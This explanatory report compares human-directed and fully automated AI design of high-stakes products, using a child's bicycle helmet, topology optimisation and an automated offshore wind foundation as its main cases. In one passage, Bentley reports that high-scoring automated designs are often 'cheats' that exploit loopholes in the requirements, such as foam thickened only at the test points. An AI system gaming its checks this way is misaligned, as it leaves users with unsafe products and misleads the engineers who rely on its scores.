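# Human-directed and fully automated AI design of high-stakes consumer products

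## What the two ways of designing are, and what makes a product high-stakes

Product design means turning a need into a description exact enough to manufacture from. Engineers have used computers for decades to draw parts and calculate loads. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs can now also propose the designs themselves, for car parts and dental crowns as well as chairs, and manufacturers have to decide how much of the process people should still do.

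In *human-directed design*, AI generates or refines options, and people set the aims, choose among the options and approve the result. In *end-to-end automated design*, software turns stated requirements into a finished design, and automatic checks replace the decisions people would have made. A middle position, *task-by-task allocation*, gives each task its own rule for whether AI is used and who or what accepts the output. The choice matters most for *high-stakes consumer products*, which are sold to or fitted for members of the public and have design faults that can injure or kill.

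### A child's bicycle helmet, stage by stage

A child's bicycle helmet has few parts (a shell, a liner of crushable foam and a strap), but its designers face most of the decisions that a car's designers face. Accounts of the design process divide it in different ways. Guidance from US and Canadian safety officials, as listed by In Compliance Magazine, has six stages: planning, concept, design, testing, manufacture and post-production. This report uses seven to show more clearly who decides what: requirement, concept, detailed design, verification, validation, release and monitoring in use.

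A requirement states what the product must do or avoid, usually in ordinary language, such as "this helmet must protect a child's head in a fall." When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wrote the national rule for bicycle helmets, it had to decide how bad a fall they should protect against. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) reports that the president of a BMX association asked for helmets that would cope with racing and jumping. CPSC declined to make the test harsher because extra protection adds cost, weight, bulk and discomfort. If those put people off wearing helmets, more protection could be lost than gained. CPSC therefore had to judge how families would behave as well as how the foam would perform.

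At the concept stage, a designer decides what sort of object will meet the requirement. Retail Consumer Products Law (2018), a legal site, reproduces a table of the tasks, which include identifying potential users, working out their needs and looking for a gap among competing products. For a helmet, a large part of the concept is how much of the head to cover. Manufacturers told CPSC that the public would not buy helmets that looked "clunky" or "bulbous". In response, the Commission cited a Bell Sports study of 1,100 helmets from accidents, in which 26% of the impacts were at the rear, most of them within 50 mm of the bottom edge. Such data narrow the choice, but someone still has to decide how much bulk to accept for more coverage.

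Detailed design fixes the dimensions and materials, and here the hard decision is the stiffness of the liner. The foam works by crushing, so that the head stops over a longer distance. CPSC treated it as a simple spring:

$$a_{peak} = V_0\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} \qquad\qquad x_{peak} = V_0\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

Here $V_0$ is the speed of impact, $k$ the stiffness of the liner, $m$ the mass of the head, $a_{peak}$ the highest deceleration and $x_{peak}$ the distance the liner crushes. The product of $a_{peak}$ and $x_{peak}$ doesn't depend on the stiffness: $a_{peak}\,x_{peak} = V_0^2$. At a given impact speed, lowering the peak deceleration therefore requires the liner to crush further. At 6.2 metres per second, the speed of the hardest drop in the US test, limiting the deceleration to 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity) takes about 13 mm of crushing, and limiting it to 250 g takes about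 16 mm. These figures are rough because real foam is not a perfect spring.

The same formulas show why helmets for young children are hard to design. The US test uses a 5 kg headform (a metal model of a head), but the head of a child under five weighs between about 2.8 and 3.9 kg. A liner that gives exactly 300 g with the 5 kg headform gives about 340 g with a 3.9 kg one. Softer foam would lower that figure, but it crushes completely ("bottoms out") in a less severe crash and then protects very little. Making the foam thicker helps only until the helmet becomes too big to wear. Whoever chooses the foam therefore has to trade protection in moderate falls against protection in severe ones, without good data on either. In 1995 CPSC proposed a lighter headform and a 250 g limit for children under five, then dropped both. It could not find out whether small children were suffering head injuries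 in helmets that had barely crushed or in helmets that had bottomed out.

*Verification* is checking that a design meets its written specification. *Validation* is checking that the product serves its users safely in real use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes the same distinction in training slides, tying verification to "specified requirements" and validation to user needs and intended uses.

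Verifying a helmet is mostly measurement. CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets*, a guide for manufacturers, describes how a laboratory takes at least eight helmets of each size and keeps two at room temperature, two in the cold, two in the heat and two under water. Technicians then strap them to a headform and drop them from 2 metres onto a flat anvil and from about 1.2 metres onto anvils shaped like a hemisphere or a kerb. One acceleration reading above 300 g fails the model. The strap may not stretch more than 30 mm under a falling 4 kg weight, the helmet may not roll off the headform, and the wearer must be able to see 105 degrees to each side. Testers still need some judgement, because they have to aim each blow at the spot likely to give the worst result. In trials for the rule, CPSC staff also found that a helmet could split from the point of impact to its edge while staying under 300 g, and the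 Commission left testers to decide when such an unusual pass calls for testing a second helmet.

A helmet can pass every one of these tests and still fail to keep a child safe. The standard headforms all have the same ratio of head breadth to head length, but children's heads vary in that ratio, and a researcher who had measured them told the Commission that it largely determines fit. CPSC also warned against wearing helmets on playground equipment, reporting that two children had died hanging from their helmet straps during play. The strap test checks that the strap holds, so its results would not have revealed this danger. Validation can catch it only if someone thinks of it or watches real children long enough to see it.

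Release is the decision to sell. CPSC's *Handbook for Manufacturing Safer Consumer Products* (2006), a staff document, advises that before release, a group chaired by a senior official review the safety findings, with members from quality assurance and consumer services. In the US, CPSC also requires third-party testing and certification for children's products that fall under a safety rule. Release requires a judgement about whether the remaining hazards are acceptable, and a person traditionally signs off on it.

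After a product is released, the company has to decide whether complaints, returned goods and accident reports are serious enough to report to CPSC. Kelley Drye's *Consumer Product Safety*, a law firm's summary, explains that a US company must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule or has a seriously hazardous defect. Someone has to judge when a handful of emails meets that standard. Recalls often follow a failed test without any injury. For example, *Helmet Recalls*, from the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute (BHSI), lists a February 2026 recall of about 3,295 helmets that did not meet the rule on staying in place.

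### Who makes each judgement

The two arrangements differ in who makes these decisions. The table describes each in its pure form.

| Stage | Human-directed design | End-to-end automated design |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | People state it, and revise it as they see options | People state it at the start; software turns it into limits it can check |
| Concept | AI proposes kinds of helmet; a designer picks one | Software generates, scores and picks |
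| Detailed design | AI tunes the foam and shell; an engineer settles the trade-offs | Software settles the trade-offs by a formula fixed in advance |
| Verification | Software or a laboratory measures; an engineer interprets odd results | The design passes or fails against fixed limits |
| Validation | People look for misuse and try the helmet on children | Simulated users and stored lists of hazards stand in for trials |
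| Release | A responsible person approves the design | The design goes forward once every check passes |
| Monitoring in use | People read the reports and decide what to change | Software sorts the reports and starts a redesign when a threshold is crossed |

Strictly speaking, end-to-end automation covers only the steps that produce a finished design. A helmet company, for example, can automate all of those steps and still have a person approve the release or an outside laboratory run the drop tests.

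In the automated column, the other rows depend heavily on the first, because a computer cannot check a requirement like "protect a child's head". It needs a *formalised requirement*, a version it can check, such as "peak deceleration below 300 g on these three anvils". This version may leave out part of the original, as the strap test leaves out the climbing frame. Both arrangements also need an *acceptance rule*, which states the condition under which a design, or part of one, may go forward, and what happens if it fails. The rule may be a numerical limit, an expert's signature or something else.

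### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

People who sell or regulate AI often promise "a human in the loop", but the phrase has two nearly opposite meanings. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides, such as a video site's software that chooses what to show and adjusts when people correct it for showing something unsuitable. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides with help from the AI. In their example, a doctor prescribes steroids for a knee injury, an AI system points out that the patient is diabetic, and the doctor either changes the prescription or explains why it should stand. The doctor would go on treating patients if somebody switched the AI off.

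In *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, Malmqvist and Barber (2026) follow that usage for a system on trial in British planning offices. Their software marks personal details in planning documents but removes nothing until an officer has confirmed each item. They contrast this with software that does the job alone and passes exceptions to a person.

Other fields use these terms in the opposite way. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), "human in the loop" means that a person must approve every action. A person "on the loop" gets status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts by itself, and a person "out of the loop" gives at most some initial instructions. An aerospace engineer and a computer scientist can therefore both promise a human in the loop and mean different things. *Humanwashing* (2026),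 a critique of the phrase, calls a typical definition so vague that it is "practically meaningless".

In human-directed design of the helmet, a designer looks at six liners from the software and decides which to use. If the software picks the liner and sends an engineer only the cases in which the predicted deceleration comes within a few g of the limit, the AI is deciding, and the process is mostly automated even if its seller calls it something else. Natarajan and colleagues point out that one kind of design can contain the other. In their manufacturing example, software detects known defects by itself, while people use the pattern of defects to design the quality strategy.

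### How the tools work

Most of the other tools depend on *simulation*. An engineer divides a digital model of the helmet into thousands of small elements and gives each the properties of foam or plastic. The computer then works out, in tiny time steps, how each element pushes on its neighbours as the helmet hits the anvil. The spring formulas above are a simulation with a single element. Simulating a crash in detail can take hours.

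*Topology optimisation* removes material where it carries little load. The engineer specifies a block of space, the forces on it, the points that hold it in place and the share of material to keep, say 30%. The program simulates the block, thins the regions that carry little load and thickens those that carry a lot, and repeats this until the shape settles. The usual version looks for the stiffest part that a given amount of material allows, which suits the anchor of a helmet strap but not the liner, because the liner has to deform in an impact.

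*Generative design* software produces many candidate designs from stated goals and constraints. In one common method, which imitates breeding, the program makes a few hundred variants, scores them, keeps the best, mixes and alters those, and repeats. Other programs learn patterns from past designs and produce similar new ones. When goals conflict, as low weight and low deceleration do, usually no single design is best on all of them. The program can then offer a set of designs, none of which can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, and a person or a formula picks one.

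Slow simulations limit how many candidate designs engineers can score, so engineers use a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation of a simulation or physical test. They might simulate 2,000 helmets with different foam densities, thicknesses and vents, then train a model that predicts peak deceleration from those inputs in a fraction of a second. Its predictions tend to be good for helmets similar to the ones it was trained on and worse for more different ones, which a search for unusual designs is likely to produce.

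*Language-model agents* connect the steps of the design process. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and an agent is such a model with access to other software. Given a written request for a helmet, an agent can write the commands that draw one in a design program, start a simulation, read the result and change the drawing. Because it can turn a request in ordinary words into a manufacturable design file, it makes an end-to-end process much easier to build. It can also stop after each step and wait for a designer.

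### One design for thousands of people, or one for each

A product's stakes depend more on whether buyers can protect themselves from a bad design than on its price. A parent buying a $30 helmet can check its size in the shop, but not the density of its foam. The US Congress gave buyers' inability to protect themselves as a reason for its consumer safety law. In a passage that CPSC staff quote in the handbook, it found that the complexity of products and the varied abilities of users often leave people unable to anticipate risks.

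The number of people a bad design reaches depends on how the product is made. *Mass-produced* goods repeat one design, including its faults, in every unit. *Helmet Recalls* lists a Bell youth helmet whose strap anchor could come loose under force. Shops sold about 2,425 of them in the United States and about 2,400 in Canada from January 2017 to January 2024. But one careful review of a design also serves every unit. If a thorough review cost $10,000, it would add about $2 to the cost of each of those roughly 4,825 helmets.

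*Custom-made* goods need a new design for each customer. A dental crown, for example, is shaped to fit one tooth, so a mistake in its shape harms one patient. The manufacturer has to pay for a review of every crown, whereas one review of a helmet design covers many units. Even a few minutes of a technician's time therefore adds to the price of each crown, which makes the pressure to automate the check stronger than it is for a helmet. But if the same program designs every crown, an error in the program can reach many patients, as the loose strap anchor reached many children, and it may be harder to notice because no two of the crowns look alike.

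## The case for AI that proposes and people who decide

Supporters of human-directed design generally accept that software can generate and score more options than a person can, but they want people to make the decisions. They believe that written requirements always leave something out, and that an experienced designer can often see what is missing by looking at a proposed design. They also want someone to be able to explain why the product makes the trade-offs it does.

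Peter Bentley, a computer scientist with three decades in generative design, argues that "generative design should not mean automated design." He wrote this for Autodesk, a design software maker where he is a visiting professor. He originally believed the opposite. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) recalls telling car designers at DaimlerChrysler that his system could assemble a design from random components and improve it until it met every objective. He says the designers were terrified of losing their jobs. Working with designers later convinced him that he needed their experience and knowledge of the field.

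Bentley argues partly from that experience and partly from values. He says designing is part of being human, so nobody wants a machine to do all of it. That argument would apply even if automated design made products safer, so it gives a parent buying a car seat little reason to care. His experience is more relevant here, though some of his conclusions from it may be out of date. In February 2023, when language models could do much less than they can now, he called it naive to expect a computer to replace an experienced designer "any time soon".

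### What the written requirement leaves out

Chip design shows the effect of incomplete requirements clearly, because a gap in the specification soon causes a failed test. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had an AI agent design two simple processors. The agent first wrote a blueprint that listed the components and how they connect, then wrote and tested each one. Its early blueprints often left out the formal definition of the instruction set (the commands the processor has to execute) or gave contradictory sizes. Components that looked fine alone then failed together, in one case because two modules encoded the same instructions differently. Mohammed now wants an engineer to fill the gaps in the blueprint before the agent continues, and to approve every fix it proposes.

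A stricter prompt and a single shared list of sizes fixed several of the errors without needing an engineer's judgement each time, and Mohammed mentions unpublished runs in which the agent worked from start to finish without human intervention. But a processor suits automation because its designers can in principle write down every instruction it must obey, whereas nobody can list everything a child's helmet must do. The danger of a strap catching on a climbing frame, for example, is easy to add to the requirements, but someone has to think of it first.

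Software that searches for high scores can exploit loopholes in the requirements. Bentley says that the highest-scoring design is quite often "nothing more than a cheat". For example, a program that scores helmets by simulated drops on six fixed points could thicken the foam at those points and thin it everywhere else. The helmet would score very well, but anyone who looked at it would notice the six lumps. Bentley therefore tells researchers to look at the designs as well as the scores. He adds that a design with a terrible score sometimes contains a very good idea, which a program that keeps only high scores would discard.

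People may also discover what they want only when they see or hear an option they don't like. Bentley describes working with the artist Gordana Novakovic, who asked for an artwork about the immune system with visible blood cells. He offered perfectly realistic cells, but she turned them down because she wanted the shapes to express her own artistic intent, which her first request hadn't mentioned. A program working only from that request could have followed it and still produced a finished artwork she didn't want.

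Designers who know what they want can still find it hard to describe it to the software. In *Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy*, Süner-Pla-Cerdà (2026) drew on 105 questionnaires from industrial designers and design students, 34 records of how designers worked with AI, and 18 interviews. Designers went through many rounds of prompts and often turned to sketches or reference images because words didn't capture the design. They also had to keep checking and correcting the output. The images poorly reflected physical properties, manufacturing limits and how a body fits an object, and designers used the tools much more for early ideas and presentation than for detailed design. Her students gathered the data during a course in spring 2025. Many of the tools were image generators, so the complaints about physical properties may not apply to an agent that can run a simulation.

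These arguments support human direction only if the person reviewing a design notices its flaws. Separate experiments have tested whether people do, and the people who wrote the helmet rule also missed things.

### Who answers for a compromise

Extra coverage makes a helmet bulkier. A formula can be used to calculate how much bulk to accept, but only after someone has decided how much coverage and bulk each matter. Supporters of human direction want that person to stay involved and to understand the design well enough to defend it.

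Joydip Saha, who manages the hands-free driving project at the carmaker Stellantis, says he won't let people use AI to "architect" a system, meaning to decide its overall structure, "because they will forget how to debug stuff" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The best thing that you can do for your career*). In a safety-critical business, he said, engineers have to be able to answer every question. On his view, an engineer's approval of a finished design means little if the engineer can't explain how the design works. His team uses AI heavily for other work. He said the team built the hands-free system for a Jeep in six weeks, when a similar project used to take between a year and 18 months.

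Designers draw a similar line when they discuss AI agents. For *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten design professionals individually for just under an hour each. Each participant heard a story about a team designing a hiking app with an imaginary AI agent called Idy, and was asked what Idy could do at each difficulty the team faced. Participants gave it jobs such as summarising meetings, sorting reference images and keeping track of earlier versions. Some also wanted it to offer counter-examples, so that a team would not settle on its first idea.

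The participants were less keen on letting the agent take over. One, identified as Dylan, would use its checklists to stay on task but "would not make it do the task components". Another, Ben, wanted suggestions at the edge of his attention, which he could use or ignore. Aaron's point was that people also get ideas from some of the work they would like to hand over. He preferred an agent that helped a designer organise her archive to one that did it automatically, because she might make new connections while handling the material herself.

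Only two of the ten participants had "designer" in their job title. Most were researchers, and all ten were discussing a hypothetical agent and an app that posed little danger to anyone. Designers also have an interest in keeping design work. The study is good evidence of what these people want, but it didn't test whether keeping an agent to those limits produces a better or safer product.

### An optimiser that pauses for an engineer

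In 2023 Dat Quoc Ha and Josephine Carstensen, engineers at MIT, built human judgement into the calculations of topology optimisation, a method that removes material where it carries little load. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (2026) cites surveys in which practitioners in several industries were generally willing to use such tools more, but complained about the time, the learning curve and tools that are "too black-box".

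Ha and Carstensen (2023), in *Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, start from the standard problem, in which the program decides how much material to put in each small element of a block:

$$\min_x\; c = U^{T}KU \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad KU = F, \quad \frac{V(x)}{V_0} = f, \quad 0 \le x \le 1$$

Here $x$ controls how full each element is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). $F$ is the set of forces on the structure, $K$ its stiffness and $U$ the distance each point moves. The compliance $c$ measures how much the structure gives under the load, so a lower value means a stiffer part. The last two conditions fix the share $f$ of the space that the material may fill and keep every element between empty and solid.

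Half-full elements would be hard to manufacture, so the program penalizes them. It makes an element's stiffness roughly proportional to the cube of its density, at least at the start. A half-full element then uses half the material of a solid one but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness, so the program gets better results by making some elements solid and others empty. It also applies a minimum feature size, $r_{min}$. Wherever it places material, it must fill a disc of that radius, so no strut can be narrower than the disc.

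An engineer who uses the method changes $r_{min}$ in chosen places:

1. The program runs for 50 rounds with the same minimum size everywhere. That is usually enough for recognisable struts to appear.
2. It stops and displays the half-formed structure. The engineer draws an ellipse around any part that looks wrong and sets a different minimum size inside it. The program blends the two sizes near the edge of the ellipse to avoid a sudden step.
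3. The program spreads the material evenly again and solves the whole problem from the beginning with the new sizes.

Ha and Carstensen also tried continuing from the half-formed structure, but that generally worked badly because by the time an engineer could see what was wrong, the optimiser had already settled on one arrangement and couldn't reach another. The engineer can repeat the steps after seeing the result. Carstensen told MIT News that the user can ask the program to "beef up or beef down" a region.

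The program doesn't always thicken what the engineer marks. In a simulated beam, the engineer marked a thin strut and doubled its minimum size. A strut that thick would have used too much material for what it added, so the program removed it and strengthened another. The finished beam was about 4% less stiff than one designed with the original minimum size throughout. In a second test, on a bracket fixed at one end, the program merged two thin struts into one thick one.

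The most informative test concerned buckling. A slender strut under compression can bow sideways and collapse at a load far below the one that would crush it. The standard calculation accounts only for stiffness, so it can produce such a strut without flagging a problem that an engineer who knows about buckling can see at once. Marking the compressed strut and raising its minimum size took 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop and doubled the load the structure could carry before buckling. But it also made the structure more flexible, raising its compliance by about 70%, from 11.08 to 18.86.

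Ha and Carstensen compared this with a program that maximises the buckling load directly. The program took 420 minutes, not counting time to tune its settings, and raised the buckling load about fivefold while making the structure only 2% more flexible. They say that engineers with enough computing power and expertise should prefer such a program. Seven hours is a long time when designing a repair in the field, one of the uses they had in mind, but very little in a car programme that lasts years.

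The result therefore partly supports both sides. The engineer noticed that buckling mattered, and the automatic program fixed it much better once someone had written it into the objective. A supporter of human direction would reply that somebody had to know to write it in, and that there might not be a program ready to handle the next unstated problem.

In the last test, rounding the inner corner of an L-shaped bracket more reduced the stress there. Ha and Carstensen report a drop of 10.8%, although the peak stresses in their figure, 1.48 before and 1.11 after, imply 25%. All these cases are simulations of textbook shapes. The method is a few years old and is relevant here mainly because it shows how little an engineer has to do to redirect an optimiser.

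### What GM and Stellantis report

In 2026, carmakers describe a similar division of work and make much larger claims about speed. The figures below are the companies' own.

At General Motors (GM), designers still begin with sketches. They used to send a body shape to engineers, who simulated the air flowing over it and returned the drag (air resistance) days or weeks later. By then the designers had often changed the shape. GM (2026) has trained a surrogate model on its own airflow simulations and connected it to the designers' sculpting software. A designer and an aerodynamics engineer can now change a roofline together and see the predicted drag in about a minute. The company says people still choose the shape. Daniel Shapiro, a GM designer, says he and his colleagues are "the ones deciding what feels like a Buick", and that they often have to work against the AI to get what they want.

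Like GM, Jaguar Land Rover follows this practice, often running hundreds or even thousands of AI drag analyses a day, according to Fast Company's *AI is eliminating one of the biggest bottlenecks of car design*. A founder of the carmaker's software supplier says the software is valuable because it lets designers and engineers settle trade-offs together.

Drag affects fuel use and range more than safety, but GM also uses machine learning to predict how a roof deforms when crushed. In a June article, GM (2026) says an analysis that took 8 to 40 hours now takes less than 5 minutes, and that physical testing "remains essential". The company doesn't say how closely the predictions match a real crush test, which matters more for a roof than the time saved. Scott Parrish, who leads the drag work, says the model "is only as good as the training data".

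GM's broadest claim comes from Sterling Anderson, its chief product officer, who has said that developing a car could take perhaps two years instead of four or five (Chemello, 2026, *GM Fully Believes AI Will Help Make Its Cars Better And Faster*). AI would account for only part of that reduction, because GM has also reorganised the work so that teams that used to wait for each other can work at the same time, a change the company calls "bigger than any one AI tool".

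Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Fiat and 12 other brands, aims to develop vehicles in 24 months. Accounts differ on how long it takes now. Lichtenberg says four years, while ClubAlfa's *Stellantis bets on artificial intelligence to cut vehicle development to two years* gives about 40 months for some of the longest programmes. According to ClubAlfa's *Filosa maps out Stellantis' strategy around iconic brands, AI and hands-free technology*, the chief executive, Antonio Filosa, said in October that the company already works in 24-month cycles. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different kinds of project.

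The claims about single tasks are more specific. Inc. Russia reports that aerodynamics specialists at Stellantis get drag figures in three minutes instead of 24 hours. Nearly everyone who told Lichtenberg about such a gain also described checking the AI's work. He notes that Stellantis's European business is losing money and that AI "can't tell you what car to make"; managers still have to decide whether anyone wants a new model.

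### A randomised trial of a design tool

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without the AI, which company accounts don't. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) ran one on software interfaces, where nobody's physical safety was at stake, in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* The researchers work for Figma, whose tool they tested, but an outside firm recruited the participants and supervised the sessions.

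Researchers recruited 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but don't usually draw them. Half of each group edited a social media page by hand. The other half could use Figma Make, which changes a design in response to written requests, and then correct the result by hand. Everyone had the same three tasks and a picture of how each finished page should look. A supervisor timed each task until the page matched the picture.

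Participants who finished were about 20% faster with the tool, on average across the three tasks. The table gives the estimated difference for each group and marks statistically significant differences with an asterisk.

| Task | Designers with the tool | Product managers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Change the page to dark colours | 1 min 21 s slower | 3 min 13 s faster |
| Add an item to a menu | 1 min 10 s faster | 4 min 34 s faster* |
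| Build a pop-up panel for comments | 7 min 41 s faster* | 15 min faster* |
| All three tasks | 7 min 30 s faster* | 22 min 46 s faster* |

The designers' total time saving only just reached statistical significance. In another version of the analysis, they saved about three minutes, which could easily be chance, and Stewart and colleagues conclude that they found no reliable overall saving for designers. The product managers' saving looks reliable. With the tool, they were also 38 percentage points more likely to finish the comment panel, the hardest task. Because the times cover only people who finished, the tool group may include some slower managers who would otherwise have given up, which could make the saving look smaller than it was.

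The trial supports the claim that AI can speed up work that people direct. It offers less support for the claim that people should decide, because the researchers had already made the important decisions. The picture showed participants exactly what to produce, so they had no unstated requirements to discover or trade-offs to settle. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks did not capture the ambiguity and changing requirements of real projects. The tool also helped the less practised group most. If a company responded by giving managers more design work, a person would still be in charge of each design, but not necessarily the experienced person Bentley's argument depends on.

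### Slower work and fewer options

Keeping people in charge takes time, and the faster the software gets, the more their time matters. Suppose a share $s$ of a development programme consists of tasks that AI makes $k$ times faster. The new length $T'$ depends on the old length $T$ as follows:

$$T' = T\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

Stellantis estimates that AI makes certain simulations up to 300 times faster, ClubAlfa reports. A speedup that large would have to apply to about half of a four-year programme to cut it to two years. Making those tasks instantaneous would save another two or three days. The remaining two years would go on physical tests, factory tools and human decisions. Waiting for people also adds time. Mohammed's agent stops for approval after each failed test, and Ha and Carstensen's optimiser needs an engineer at the screen after 50 rounds. Supporters of human direction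 accept these delays in order to catch mistakes early.

Supporters of this approach also accept that people can look at only a few of the designs that software can produce. When Bentley offered Novakovic a program for generating her own cell shapes, she asked whether she would have to look through hundreds or thousands of them, and decided to make the shapes out of clay instead. The number of designs to review grows quickly with the number of goals. If ten designs are enough to show the range of compromises between a helmet's weight and its protection, adding price as a third goal takes about 100 designs at the same spacing, and five goals take about 10,000. Bentley recommends offering a small number of good options, or a few controls that a designer can adjust without making the design unworkable.

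Someone or something then has to choose the small number, and current searches are too large for a person to do it. GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs before building a single cell (Lichtenberg, 2026). An engineer spending one minute on each would need 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Software therefore has to reject nearly all the designs before anyone sees them, possibly including the one an experienced engineer would have picked.

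## The case for automating the whole design

A person who only picks from the last few candidates has little control over the result but still delays it. Supporters of end-to-end automation conclude that people should put their effort into the rules for rejecting designs and let software apply those rules all the way to a finished product.

Advocates of full automation don't have to claim that a language model understands engineering. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that language models don't understand physics well enough for reliable design, so it puts validated engineering software inside the design loop. The language model proposes a shape, which passes only if it stays within fixed limits in a physics simulation.

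A solver gives the same result for the same input every time, but a tired reviewer may not. Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026), in *TO-Agents*, list fatigue and inconsistency among the drawbacks of having people judge every round of a design. Simulation can also expose failures that visual inspection misses, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can It Actually Work?* when they had AI agents design small mechanisms. For example, a gripper may pick up an object properly but put it down in a position that prevents the next grasp. Following Bentley's advice to look at the designs as well as the scores might not reveal a fault like that.

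Automation also lets a company consider many more designs. *Challenges in Creating Effective Automated Design Environments* (Garlan, Schmerl and colleagues, 2024) reports that designers in manufacturing typically compare a handful of options drawn from past experience. The researchers' own tool for aircraft parts generated thousands. The paper also reports that redesigning by hand costs so much that companies rarely change a chosen plan, even when material prices or suppliers change. A company with an automated process could run it again after such a change.

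Finally, software can log every calculation, so an investigator can find the step that produced a bad dimension, whereas a human designer may never write down the reasons for rejecting an option.

### The AI Engineer

The most complete demonstration comes from Zhejiang University in China, where Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, built a system called The AI Engineer. Its product is not a consumer good. It designed a floating steel foundation of about 5,000 tonnes for a 20-megawatt (MW) offshore wind turbine. The work went through four phases:

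1. **Specification.** A language model turns a written request into settings that other programs can read. The request covers the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the rules of a classification society, a body that certifies ships and offshore structures.
2. **Optimisation.** Starting from an existing reference foundation, a topology optimiser works out where the material should go. The system enlarges the result to suit the turbine, then adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes over 100 rounds to find the lightest version that stays within the limits. Another program simulates the foundation in wind and waves.
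3. **Drawings and report.** The system produces engineering drawings and a design report.
4. **Review.** An automated reviewer scores the design, and the search stops only if the score is high enough.

The enlargement follows a simple rule. The foundation's depth stays the same, and its horizontal dimensions grow by a factor that starts at

$$s_0 = \sqrt{\frac{P_{target}}{P_{base}}}$$

where $P$ is the power of the turbine. A foundation for a turbine four times as powerful therefore starts out twice as wide, and the system then corrects the factor to save steel.

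The limits in the second phase come from design codes. The platform may tilt no more than 5 degrees on average and 10 degrees at its peak in operation. No steel member may carry more than its allowed stress. The structure's natural frequency must stay away from the rates at which the rotor turns and the blades pass the tower, because a match would make the structure resonate. Calculated fatigue damage over 25 years may reach only a third of what the welds can take.

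When a step fails, the system uses the error message to choose from a predefined set of corrections. It can rebuild a poor mesh (the division of the model into small elements) or change the dimensions of a tube that carries 105% of its allowed stress. If a solver doesn't converge on an answer, the system may loosen the solver's tolerance. The predefined list makes each correction traceable, but engineers still have a reason to read the log because a looser tolerance can make the answer less accurate.

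The automated reviewer gives a design between 0 and 100 points on each of five measures and combines them:

$$S = 0.15\,s_{capacity} + 0.30\,s_{steel} + 0.25\,s_{cost} + 0.15\,s_{construction} + 0.15\,s_{fatigue}$$

The search stops when $S$ reaches 85 and no single measure is below 60. Steel and cost make up 55% of the score and fatigue life only 15%, so a design with the lowest permitted fatigue score could reach 94 if it scored perfectly on everything else. It would still have to satisfy all the separate strength, stability and fatigue limits. The score therefore mostly measures how economical a foundation is, and safety depends mostly on the fixed limits.

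Yu and colleagues compared their automated design with TuQiang, a 20 MW foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. The automated design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278, which saves about 450 tonnes in total. Its estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower. In simulations of extreme seas, its motions were similar to TuQiang's or smaller.

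However, the system drew on earlier human work. The researchers calibrated the reviewer on 11 real projects, including TuQiang. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are co-authors, and the engineer supplied design information from the project. The comparison is good evidence that software can improve on a strong human design, but weaker evidence that software could have replaced the two years of work that came before.

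### One design and one certificate

The researchers sent their highest-scoring design, with 91 points, to the China Classification Society (CCS), which gave it Approval in Principle, an independent judgement that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules. The result is impressive for an automated design, and few other systems have had any outside review.

Yu and colleagues go further and say the certificate confirms that their scoring threshold is a "faithful predictor" of professional judgement. One approval can't establish that, because they submitted no design that scored below 85, so nobody knows whether CCS would have approved one that scored 70. Even for high-scoring designs, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 5%. A proper test would be to send CCS a dozen designs with a wide range of scores, hide the scores from the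 assessors, and see which designs they rejected.

There is also reason to expect many lower-scoring designs to pass regulatory review. The researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed, so roughly nine in ten of those projects scored below it.

Their other evidence is a comparison on the 11 reference projects. The team scored each project again using published classification rules, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 means both methods put the projects in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. That is fairly strong agreement for so few projects. But all 11 were real projects, so the comparison doesn't show how the reviewer would score a foundation that ought to fail. The paper also reports close agreement on 89% of projects, which isn't possible with 11 projects. Eight out of nine would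 round to 89%, so that figure may leave out two projects.

The design that CCS certified was not quite the software's own either. CCS assessors raised three rounds of questions, first about the basic rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. Yu and colleagues write that "we responded with supplementary analyses and design revisions", so the researchers handled this stage, perhaps using the system to do the calculations. They don't list the revisions. They say the log helped them trace each question to the calculation behind the disputed figure.

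Approval in Principle covers only the concept. The system doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans for the shipyard, and the researchers say people remain entirely responsible for detailed design and construction. The effects of breaking waves still need to be tested in a wave tank. The language model makes somewhat different decisions from run to run, so only the solvers provide the consistency that supporters value. For regulatory work, the researchers recommend running the system several times.

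They expect the method to work wherever engineers have a reliable solver, written performance limits and earlier designs for comparison. A bicycle helmet arguably meets all three conditions, but CPSC could not find out whether small children needed softer or stiffer foam, and a solver cannot supply a performance limit when nobody knows how to set it.

### Engineering.ai and a drone wing

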